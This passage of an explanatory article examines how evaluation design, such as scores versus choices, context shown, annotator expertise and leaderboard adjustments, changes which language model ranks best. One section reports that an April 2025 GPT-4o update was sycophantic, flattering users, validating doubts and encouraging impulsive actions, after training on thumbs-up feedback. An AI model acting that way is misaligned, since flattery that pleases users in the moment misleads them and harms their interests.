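| Scores: reply 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Human annotators' answers in the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 58%, but in its tables 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

In about three quarters of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The two formats produced opposite preferences for 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs on which both produced a preference. Ties also caused most of the disagreement between annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, where everyone used the same format.

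The number of ties depends partly on small design decisions. The choice screen labelled the option for equal replies "Use Sparingly", but nothing discouraged annotators from giving two replies the same score. In a related analysis, Bansal and colleagues rounded the average of three scores to a whole number. If they also did so here, replies averaging 4.67 and 5.33 would count as tied. Both details could help explain why scores produced ties on 41% of pairs and choices on 31%.

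Annotators who use the same format also disagree. When all annotators made choices, one annotator's answer matched the combined answer of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side was a tie. By the same rule, scores and choices agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format reduced agreement no more than changing the annotator did. The format could still have a modest effect, because the 63.1% compares two combined judgements, which should be more stable than one person's answer. The rule is also lenient, since two unrelated sets of answers with these proportions of ties would agree about 56% of the time.

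One example shows how the format might matter. Alpaca had to write a fill-in-the-blank question about the word "peeling" while following a long list of rules. Of the three annotators who chose between two replies, two preferred the livelier one, and one annotator called the other reply "kind of boring in comparison". The annotators who gave scores mostly listed broken rules, and they gave the livelier reply 1 or 2 points out of 7 and the duller one 4 or 5. Perhaps people check a single reply against its instructions but judge two replies by their most obvious difference, much as Hsee's students relied on different qualities when they saw one option or two. However, the paper's abstract describes a different tendency, in which annotators score denser replies higher but choose the more accurate ones, so the direction of any general effect is unclear.

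Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators to score two replies shown together. The resulting preferences differed from those based on separate scores on 58% of pairs, almost as often as annotators' direct choices differed from them. This could mean that seeing the replies together matters more than having to choose between them, or that any two rounds of judgements would differ about this much.

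### The same annotators using both formats

Different people gave the scores and made the choices, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences between the two groups. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by having the same 33 graduate students do both. The students judged 720 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choosing one of the two or "no preference". The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

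| | Same answer | Opposite replies preferred | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's scores and choices | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Two people's choices | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two people's scores | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |

Students agreed with themselves across formats slightly better than they agreed with each other within one format. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scores and choices may measure different things, but establishing that would also require knowing how often the students would repeat their own answers in the same format. The closest available figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose participants repeated 68% of their preferences overall, including 74% of strong ones and 59% of slight ones. Those participants judged other texts, but if the students were similarly consistent, ordinary inconsistency could account for most of the mismatch between formats.

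Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that most pairs that sharply divided students in one format did not do so in the other. They conclude that the format affects which items are difficult. But only two students judged each pair, so repeating the same format would probably also have produced disagreements on many pairs that had not divided students the first time.

Choices had a clearer advantage over scores in a study of art experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. Five experts judged each type of painting, both by scoring the paintings and by choosing between pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.37 for direct choices and 0.31 for preferences derived from each expert's scores for the same pairs. Kendall's W, which measures how closely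 several rankings agree on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for choices and 0.70 for scores.

The second comparison favours choices partly because each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but scored it only once per aspect. The experts spent about 108 hours on choices and 7 on scores, so an evaluator with a fixed budget could collect scores from many more people. The experts also scored the paintings first and made their choices after a two-day break, when they already knew the paintings. When the researchers repeated some pairs, individual experts gave the same answer 78 to 93% of the time. Trained judges with detailed criteria may therefore be more consistent than people asked which chatbot reply they like.

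Research on text also gives mixed results. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared marking errors in one translation at a time with judging two side by side, and reported that annotators agreed more when they saw the translations together. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) compared two formats that both showed five summaries. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.59 when annotators picked the best summary, but 0.46 when they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked on a redesigned screen. The six annotators had used the old screen for six months, and agreement on the new one rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop.

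### Whether the format changes the winning model

Reversals on individual pairs matter less to an evaluator if they cancel out, so Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format affects which model wins. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 replies and each reward model selected the one it ranked highest. Annotators then used both formats to compare the selected replies with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

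When annotators chose between replies, ordinary Alpaca replies won 33.9% of the time. Using the reward model trained on scores to select replies raised this win rate by 5.3 points, and using the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2. When annotators scored replies instead, the gains were 5.0 points with the model trained on scores and 4.3 with the model trained on choices. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favours the model trained on the same kind of judgement.

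The human results suggest that the model trained on choices did better when annotators made choices, and that the two models were about level when annotators gave scores. The 5.9-point lead under choices is about twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference. The 0.7-point difference in the other direction under scores is far smaller than its standard error, which could be as large as three points, so the results don't establish that the ranking reversed.

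More frequent ties probably don't explain why the lead disappeared. Each tie counts as half a win, which pulls win rates towards 50%, but if ties were as common as in the 500 Alpaca pairs, they would only reduce a 5.9-point lead to about 5 points. Chance is harder to rule out, because the 6.6-point change in the lead could be as little as 1.6 times its standard error.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's evaluations provide more support for a reversal. In a repeat with a different type of reward model, the version trained on scores led by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the responses, but trailed by 43.9% to 47.3% when it chose between them. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training judgements, so each reward model may just have learned what GPT-3.5-Turbo favours in one format. The results are therefore weak evidence of what people would prefer.

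### Summaries judged with and without the article

Changing what annotators read can have a larger effect than changing how they answer. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu and colleagues compared four ways of judging summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles:

- **Summary alone.** Annotators imagined that the text summarised a longer news article and said how good it was.
- **With the article.** They judged whether the summary contained all the important points and only those.
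- **With a reference summary.** They judged how much of its information matched a summary written by a person.
- **Fact by fact.** They checked whether each fact in the reference summary appeared in the new one. The researchers then reduced the scores of summaries longer than the reference.

The average scores annotators gave 12 summarisation systems without seeing the article had a correlation of 0.926 with those given when the article was shown. Showing the article barely changed the order of the systems, even though the question had changed too. Scores given without the article had almost no correlation with similarity to the reference (−0.06) or with the fact-by-fact results (0.05). With only 12 systems, however, a correlation near zero could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The 0.926 estimate is much more precise, with a 95% interval from about 0.75 to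 0.98.

Length explains much of the similarity between judgements made with and without the article. Average summary length ranged from 56 to 78 words across systems, and it correlated strongly with score both without the article (0.83) and with it (0.88). Annotators favoured longer summaries even when the instruction told them to consider whether a summary contained *only* the important points. After removing the linear effect of length, the two sets of scores still correlate at about 0.74, so annotators were also responding to something else that they noticed with or without the article.

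In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, annotators ranked summaries by how well they covered the main details before reading the article. Given these results, showing the article first might not have changed the winner. It also might not have made the ranking a better measure of coverage, if annotators who had the article still preferred longer summaries.

Annotators may form an impression of a summary and then stick to it. Liu and colleagues looked at four people who had each judged summaries of about 20 articles both with and without seeing the article. Their scores with the article correlated more closely with their own scores without it (0.40) than with other annotators' scores for the same summaries with the article (0.19). The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with agreement across all annotators, which was lower with the article (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22) than without it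 (0.35).

### GPT-3 against models trained on news summaries

A second set of summaries included some from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and T0, both general-purpose models, and some from BART and BRIO, which had been trained further on CNN/Daily Mail summaries. The last column of the table gives the share of the reference's facts that each model included, without adjustment for length. The other scores run from 1 to 5.

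| | Words | Summary alone | With the article | Similarity to reference | Reference facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8% |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7% |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 42.9% |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 29.5% |
| Reference summary | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 came first when annotators saw no reference summary and last when they compared its summaries with one. The reversal between GPT-3 and BRIO is unlikely to be due to chance. If the gap between their scores typically varied by a point from one article to the next, both differences would be about three times their standard error. Length can't explain GPT-3's lead over BART, because the two models' summaries had the same average length.

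For example, the reference summary of a report on a football match said that Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty after Arsenal's goalkeeper ran into Oscar, and that Didier Drogba replaced Oscar at half-time. BRIO's summary included seven of the reference's nine facts. GPT-3's included only three, but added that television pundits thought the referee should have given a penalty. Annotators who saw the article rated GPT-3's summary higher, with an average of 4.00 to BRIO's 3.33, while those who saw the reference rated BRIO's higher, with 3.66 to GPT-3's 3.33.

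Here the preferred model depends on the summary's purpose, because the reference defines what the summary should contain. BART and BRIO had learned to write summaries like the references, so comparing summaries with the references favored them. Judging by resemblance to the reference makes sense for a publisher who wants that house style. But it is a poor guide to what readers like, because annotators who saw no reference gave the human-written summaries the lowest scores of all.

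### Agreement and statistical power

The fact-by-fact method produced much more agreement than the others, with an alpha of about 0.75. It gives annotators little room to disagree, since they only have to decide whether a particular fact is present. But someone still has to write the reference summary, and that person's view of what mattered affects every result.

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods' statistical power by repeatedly drawing samples from the judgements, testing for a difference between each pair of systems, and counting how often the test found one. The fact-by-fact method had more power than general scores for similarity to the reference. The two methods without a reference also had more power than those with one, but they measured something else. If annotators consistently reward length, an evaluation can have high power to detect which system writes more.

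Few researchers check whether their samples are large enough. Liu and colleagues surveyed 55 summarisation papers from 2022 and found that 39 included human evaluation. None of the 39 reported a power analysis, and about 93% of the reported samples had 200 documents or fewer.

### Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

Machine translation researchers have debated these design decisions for much longer. WMT, an annual conference that runs translation competitions, used five-point scores in 2006, rankings as its official method from 2008 to 2016, and scores on a continuous scale from 2017. By then, translation systems had improved enough that the choice of method affected claims that they had matched human translators.

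In 2018, a group of researchers claimed that machine translation had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, based on annotators' scores for single sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations, either as isolated sentences or as whole documents. The table gives the human translation's win rate, excluding ties.

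| | Single sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Which better expresses the source's meaning? | 46% (86 of 189) | 58% (104 of 178) |
| Which is better English? | 62% (106 of 172) | 69% (99 of 143) |

When annotators judged meaning, the machine was slightly ahead for sentences and the human translator was ahead for documents. The shift of 13 points is about two and a half times its standard error. However, the result for sentences is compatible with a true win rate of 50% or a little more, so the evidence that context helped the human translator is stronger than the evidence that the preference reversed. The statistical tests treat all judgements as independent, although several annotators judged the same documents.

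In one article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. An annotator who sees only one of those sentences can't notice the inconsistency. Such mistakes were especially likely because the machine translated each sentence separately.

The human translator also did better when annotators judged the English without seeing the Chinese. Läubli and colleagues had expected the opposite, because fluency was thought to be the machine's main strength. They suggest that annotators who knew Chinese may have favoured the machine's more literal translations. It is unclear whether hiding the Chinese caused the difference, because the annotators who didn't see it were different people and answered a different question.

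### Different annotators and different formats

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) largely separated the effect of the annotators from the effect of the answer format. Crowd workers scored translations from the 2020 WMT competition from 0 to 6. For each language pair, six professional translators used the same scale, and six other professionals marked every error, up to five per segment of text. A minor error usually carried a penalty of 1 point, a major error 5, and an unreadably garbled segment 25.

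The table shows how the ranks of some translations changed. Each language pair had ten competitors, including human translations, though WMT had ranked only nine for Chinese to English.

| | Original WMT scores | Crowd scores | Professional scores | Professional error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English to German* | | | | |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| *Chinese to English* | | | | |
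| Human translation B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Their full rankings were almost identical. Two neighbouring systems swapped places for English to German, and two others tied for Chinese to English when the professionals gave scores. Switching from crowd workers to professionals on the same scale made a much larger difference.

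Some of the crowd's unusual results may be noise. The crowd's average scores for Chinese to English all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and each segment had only one crowd score, compared with three professional ones. But the human paraphrase, which linguists had reworded to be less literal, suggests a real difference in standards. Freitag and colleagues argue that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check, whereas professionals can recognise a correct translation that uses different words. What annotators saw may also have contributed to the original WMT results. For Chinese to English, they compared each translation with a human-written English version instead of the Chinese source.

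The two professional methods agreed less about individual segments than about systems. Their Kendall correlation for segments was about 0.5, so they ranked two segments in the same order about three quarters of the time, ignoring ties. Most of these differences evidently cancelled out in the system averages. Freitag and colleagues still recommend error marking for close comparisons because it separated similar systems more clearly.

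Error marking also lets an evaluator change the criterion without asking annotators again. In English-to-German translation, the system eTranslation had fewer penalty points per segment than Tohoku for fluency (0.56 against 0.61) but more for accuracy (1.78 against 1.40). Tohoku ranked higher overall because mistranslations accounted for most of the major errors. A client who cared only about fluent German might prefer eTranslation, though its lead in fluency is small and could be due to chance.

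## What public leaderboards and measured task performance show

In the annotation studies, researchers chose the texts and the question, but chatbot users write their own prompts and have their own reasons for preferring a reply. Arena, a voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, records such preferences on a large scale and publishes separate rankings for different kinds of prompt. If people's purposes often determine which model they prefer, those rankings should differ.

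### The leading models overall and in creative writing

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. About 16% of the votes counted towards Arena's creative-writing ranking of the same date. The table gives the scores of the ten models ranked highest overall, with their ranks in brackets.

| | Overall | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 (1) | 1,518 (4) |
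| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 (2) | 1,521 (2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 (3) | 1,504 (5) |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 (4) | 1,488 (12) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 (5) | 1,518 (3) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 (6) | 1,501 (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 (7) | 1,498 (7) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 (8) | 1,525 (1) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 (9) | 1,492 (9) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 (10) | 1,489 (11) |

Claude Fable 5.2 rises from eighth overall to first in creative writing, and Meta's Muse Wonder falls from fourth to twelfth. The expected win rates change less. On this scale, a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a ten-point lead means about 51.4% and a 35-point lead about 55%. Against Fable 5.2, Muse Wonder's expected win rate falls from 51.4% overall to 44.7% in creative writing, and Gemini 4 Carbon's falls from 53.6% to 49.0%.

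Scores for a single category are also uncertain. In Arena's creative-writing ranking of March 2026, nine of the top ten scores had margins of error between 9 and 26 points. Fable 5.2 was only weeks old in November, so its score probably rested on few votes, and its seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon could easily be due to chance. Its 37-point lead over Muse Wonder is less likely to be due to chance, because even if both scores had margins of 20 points, the margin for the gap would be about 28. But Muse Wonder's overall lead is only ten points, so the evidence that its win rate drops in creative writing is stronger than the evidence that the order reverses.

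The overall ranking depends on how many votes each kind of prompt gets. If overall scores are roughly vote-weighted averages, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by about 31 points on everything except creative writing, and the two would tie overall only if creative writing supplied about four fifths of the votes.

The contrast is weaker in coding. Gemini 4 Carbon also came first in Arena's ranking for software and IT prompts, by one point, but other models had led a few weeks earlier. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings, put Claude Fable 5 two points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 overall in September and one point behind it in coding. The overall scores had margins of error of four and five points, and according to the summary, such gaps should be treated as ties.

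Arena has also ranked models on expert prompts since November 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes these as the 5.5% of prompts with the deepest reasoning and the most specific requests. It also reports that they separate models more sharply than ordinary prompts do. This sharper separation could change the order of models that are nearly tied overall, even if people wanted the same qualities from every reply.

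### Agreement across the whole list

Most models hold roughly the same position in the overall and creative-writing rankings. In a sample of 63 models, taken at regular intervals from 20th place to 423rd, the two ranks have a correlation of about 0.98, and the median model moves ten places. Creative-writing votes also count towards the overall ranking, which raises the correlation slightly. But among the top ten models, the rank correlation is only 0.37. Fifteen of the 45 pairs change order, and none of those fifteen is more than 25 points apart overall.

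The same modest changes in score could produce both correlations. The full list runs from chatbots of 2023 to the best models of 2026, and a shift of 20 points is too small to move an early chatbot past a current one, though it can easily reorder ten models that all lie within 26 points of each other. Someone choosing between the leading models therefore can't rely much on a high correlation across the full list.

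Further down, some changes in rank differ by developer in a way that independent errors would be unlikely to produce. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rank 186th and 187th overall, but 141st and 221st in creative writing. OpenAI's GPT-5 is 40 places above Claude Opus 4 overall and 68 places below it in creative writing. GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-120b, also from OpenAI, fall by 60 and 49 places, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 climbs 44. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 climbs from 96th to 71st, so the weakness in creative writing is limited to some of the company's models. Moves of 50 places may still reflect modest differences in score, because many models in the middle of the list have similar scores.

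A version of StableLM comes last in both rankings, more than a hundred places below the original GPT-4. Yet when Shaib and colleagues asked which summary best captured the main details, StableLM beat GPT-4. Changing the kind of prompt mostly reorders models with similar scores, whereas asking about a single criterion reversed the order of two models that are far apart in both rankings. Someone voting on a short story is still choosing the better reply overall, so a model that is better in nearly every respect will usually win. When the question is about one criterion, the model's other advantages no longer count.

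Comparing Arena's categories also can't isolate the effect of purpose. A creative-writing prompt produces different outputs from a coding prompt, and it probably comes from a different person. Claude may do better in creative writing because it writes better stories, because people who ask for stories have different tastes, or both. The instruction to voters, meanwhile, hardly changes between categories. A novelist can learn from the category rankings which model other people preferred for similar requests, but not whether those people would have chosen differently if Arena had asked another question about the same stories.

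### How Arena adjusts for length and formatting

Arena can produce a different ranking from the same votes by adjusting for the style of the replies. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this adjustment, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + Σ γ_k·z_k).

Here z_k is the difference between the two replies on style feature k, and γ_k is how strongly that difference influences votes. The four features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, LMSYS calculated (x_A − x_B)/(x_A + x_B), where x is the length or the count, and then normalised the result. Dividing by the total makes the same difference count for more between short replies. Replies of 40 and 20 tokens (words or parts of words) give 0.33 before normalisation, while replies of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02.

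A computer fits the scores and the style weights to the votes together. It can separate the effect of length from the effect of the model because a model's replies are longer than its rival's on some prompts and shorter on others. If the longer reply tends to win whichever model wrote it, the weight on length is larger, and a model's score rises less from wins in which its reply was longer.

Length had a weight of 0.249, and the three formatting features had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time when the two models are equally good. A reply with one more unit of any single formatting feature would win less than 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer replies contain more lists.

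The table shows how some models' ranks changed in 2024. Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment.

| | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus before the adjustment for length and formatting, and eight places below it afterwards. Both rankings use the same votes, but the first reflects which model people chose, while the second estimates which they would have chosen if the replies had matched in length and formatting.

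The effects of category and style can also add up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked sixth overall and second on hard prompts, and it tied for first on hard prompts after the adjustment for style.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer. LMSYS describes the analysis as observational and notes that a reply that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. The regression would attribute some of that real quality to length and penalise the model for it. A randomised trial that varied length while keeping content the same could separate the effects of length and quality, and LMSYS said it hoped to run one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. There too, whether to adjust depends on what the reader wants to know, since a user who has to wait for replies may care about speed.

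Adjusting for style with a single set of weights also assumes that style matters equally for every kind of request. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it went back to the unadjusted formula for its search ranking. Arena has published the history of its text rankings with and without the adjustment, so readers can check how often the adjustment reverses the order of today's leading models.

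### New sources of votes

A leaderboard can change even when the models and the formula for ranking them stay the same. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models, and in May it started counting those votes. These comparisons occur mid-conversation and involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. Counting them gives more weight to the preferences of people who make such requests.

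In the new votes, people also favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, as it had for style. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* code lets other evaluators add similar terms. Arena's terms correct for the two biases but do not restore the old mix of prompts. That mix was not neutral either, because the share of votes that comes from coding depends on who visits the site.

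### Different conversations and different qualities

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) gave people more direction in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. Participants were asked to hold some conversations on any subject, some about their values, and some about a controversial issue. Because the same people took part in all three kinds, PRISM comes closer than Arena to separating the effect of a conversation's purpose from differences between voters. But participants still wrote their own prompts, so the replies also differed between kinds of conversation. A model that refuses to discuss abortion will lose points for it in a conversation about a controversial issue but not in one about recipes, even though the participant may want frank answers in both.

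PRISM also found that the models' ranking depended on which people the researchers sampled. That matters for any comparison with Arena, whose voters choose to take part and don't represent the public.

In HUMAINE, a study by Prolific, more than 23,000 people in the United States and Britain talked to pairs of models from a set of 28. They then judged which model in each pair did the task better, communicated better, adapted more smoothly, earned more of their trust, and was better overall. Each person answered every question about the same two conversations, so a difference between the rankings can't come from new prompts or new voters.

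Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a probability of about 96% that it was truly the best-liked model. When Prolific later tested Gemini 3 Pro, it led on task performance, adaptiveness and trust, but DeepSeek V3 led on communication style. Gemini 3 Pro may have been better in all three areas where it led, or people who liked it may have rated it highly on all three for that reason.

Some questions also produce much less information than others. Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Most everyday conversations don't show people whether a model is safe, so a ranking on trust depends on the minority of conversations in which participants picked one model over the other.

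### A GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI gave a small share of users an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, before deciding in April 2025 whether to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that those users seemed to like the update and that the automatic tests looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April because of the positive signals from users.

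The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

Part of the cause was a reward OpenAI had added in training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked a reply at that moment. Someone who asks about leaving their job can like a reply that agrees with them and still say, if asked a week later, that they wanted honest advice.

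The case shows that a difference between two kinds of judgement can affect a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a question's wording, because the testers also differed from ordinary users in expertise, in how closely they examined the model and in what they were looking for. OpenAI published no win rates for either group. It also had no specific test for sycophancy before release, so nobody had been asked directly about the most relevant problem.

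### Votes and test scores

Votes can't show whether a model helps people do something. Tests with correct answers measure part of this, and they rank the leading models differently from Arena. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on an index of test results, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Five days later, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall ranking, Fable 5.2 was eighth, and no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen.

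GPT-6.2 Astra may have been too new to have enough votes, but its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been on Arena's text leaderboard since September and was only about three points behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the index. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, also noted that OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than in human preferences. Much of the gap could come from differences in the tasks, since the index includes hard scientific problems that few visitors to a chat site would submit.

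Which model tests better also depends on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares scores that combine many tests. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Differences in taste or wording could not have produced that reversal. Some people who disagree about which model is better simply need it for different tasks.

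### Summaries that help with some tasks

Researchers can measure how useful summaries are by giving people a task and seeing how well they do it. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani and colleagues, 1999) describes an early large trial, run in 1998 under TIPSTER, a US government research programme on text processing. In one part of the trial, people decided whether documents were relevant to a topic. Summaries as short as 17% of the original nearly halved the time they needed, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

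That result concerns a single use, while *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) compared three. Participants answered questions about a text, classified it, or judged how similar it was to another text. Summaries helped more with classification and similarity, which require only a general idea of the text, than with answering questions.

The ranking of the summarisers also depended on the task, mainly for general-purpose models prompted to summarise. These models did relatively better on classification and similarity than on question answering, because they wrote in more general terms and left out details. Models trained specifically to summarise ranked similarly on all three tasks.

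This is some of the best evidence that reversals matter outside annotation studies. Participants did not say which summary they preferred, so neither a leading question nor a liking for fluent prose could have directly influenced the result. The summaries also stayed the same while the task changed. The result supports one explanation for Shaib and colleagues' findings, that a summary with more material does better on coverage whatever readers think of it in general. But a task still reflects somebody's choices, because whoever writes the questions about a text decides which details count, much as the writer of a reference summary does.

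### Users, outside judges and programmers

People who work with a model may judge it differently from people who only read what it produced. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced a framework called HALIE to examine this. Participants used four models for conversation, answering questions, crosswords, summarising and inventing metaphors. The researchers recorded the whole process as well as the final text, and collected both users' impressions and outside judgements. They also asked users about enjoyment and a sense of ownership, which an outside judge can't assess from the finished text.

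Models that performed better on their own did not always perform better when working with a user. A writer may prefer a model whose suggestions are easy to correct, even if another model's unedited drafts are better. The four models are long obsolete, so their ranking no longer matters, but using a model still differs from judging its output. In most of the annotation studies, annotators judged outputs they had not asked for and would never use.

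Programming makes it easier to compare preference with performance, because researchers can time the work and test the code. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar and colleagues had more than 200 programmers complete coding tasks with help from one of several models, through either chat or automatic suggestions. Models with better test scores generally made programmers more productive, but large differences in test scores did not bring equally large differences in productivity. The programmers' preferences, measured by how often they accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, did not correspond to their productivity.

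Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real World LLM Coding Abilities* describes a tool that offers programmers two code suggestions as they work and ranks models by which ones they choose. The prompts are realistic and the users have a real purpose, but they choose before anyone knows whether the code will save time. This is a problem for leaderboards based on such choices, because programmers can lose time repairing a suggestion they accepted or get the right idea from one they rejected.

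A later experiment suggests that people can misjudge how much help they received even after finishing a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025 and current models are far more capable, so the slowdown can't be assumed to apply today. The study also compared AI with no AI, not one model with another. But if developers can be wrong about whether a tool helped at all, they may also misjudge which of two good models helped more.

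The ranking of two tools can also reverse depending on when researchers measure performance. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students with only their notes and textbooks, but 17% worse than them in a later exam without the chatbot. A version designed to give hints improved practice results even more and largely avoided the harm in the exam. On these results, someone who wants homework finished would rank the plain chatbot above the textbook, while someone who wants to learn would rank it below.

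Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents, models that carry out longer tasks with tools, based partly on what happens during the work. The signals include whether users download the files an agent produces, and whether they complain or try again. Choosing such measures also means choosing a question, and Arena has had to revise some of them. Its steerability score originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time earned nothing. In September, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge. In October, it replaced a score for recovering from failed commands with one for how rarely commands fail, and many models changed position even though their behavior was the same.

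## Whether automated judges and reward models follow the question

Human judgements are too expensive to collect again for every new version of a model, so evaluators often use an automated judge instead, usually after checking how often it agrees with human annotators. That check covers only the question the annotators answered. For example, an automated judge that matched annotators' general preferences between news summaries would favour GPT-4 over StableLM, the wrong choice for a reader who cares most about the main details.

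### Four automatic methods and 36 comparisons

Shaib and colleagues compared three pairs of models on three collections of articles, using four questions, which gave 36 comparisons, each with a winner chosen by the annotators. They counted how often each of four automatic methods picked the same winner. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, and BERTScore measures how similar the two are in meaning. G-Eval uses a GPT model to score each summary. GPT-4, used as a judge, ranked the summaries given the same instructions as the annotators.

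| | Receives the question | Same winner as annotators |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | No | 78% (28 of 36) |
| GPT-4 as judge | Yes | 78% (28 of 36) |
| BERTScore | No | 56% (20 of 36) |
| G-Eval | Apparently not | 44% (16 of 36) |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that all four methods predict preferences better than chance. This is wrong for G-Eval, which picked the human winner no more than half the time. Guessing could also easily produce BERTScore's 20 correct answers out of 36. The comparisons reuse the same three models and the same articles, so they contain less information than 36 independent tests.

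GPT-4 also judged its own summaries in two of the three pairs. Annotators usually preferred those summaries, so a bias towards its own writing would have raised its accuracy.

### How well a method can do without the question

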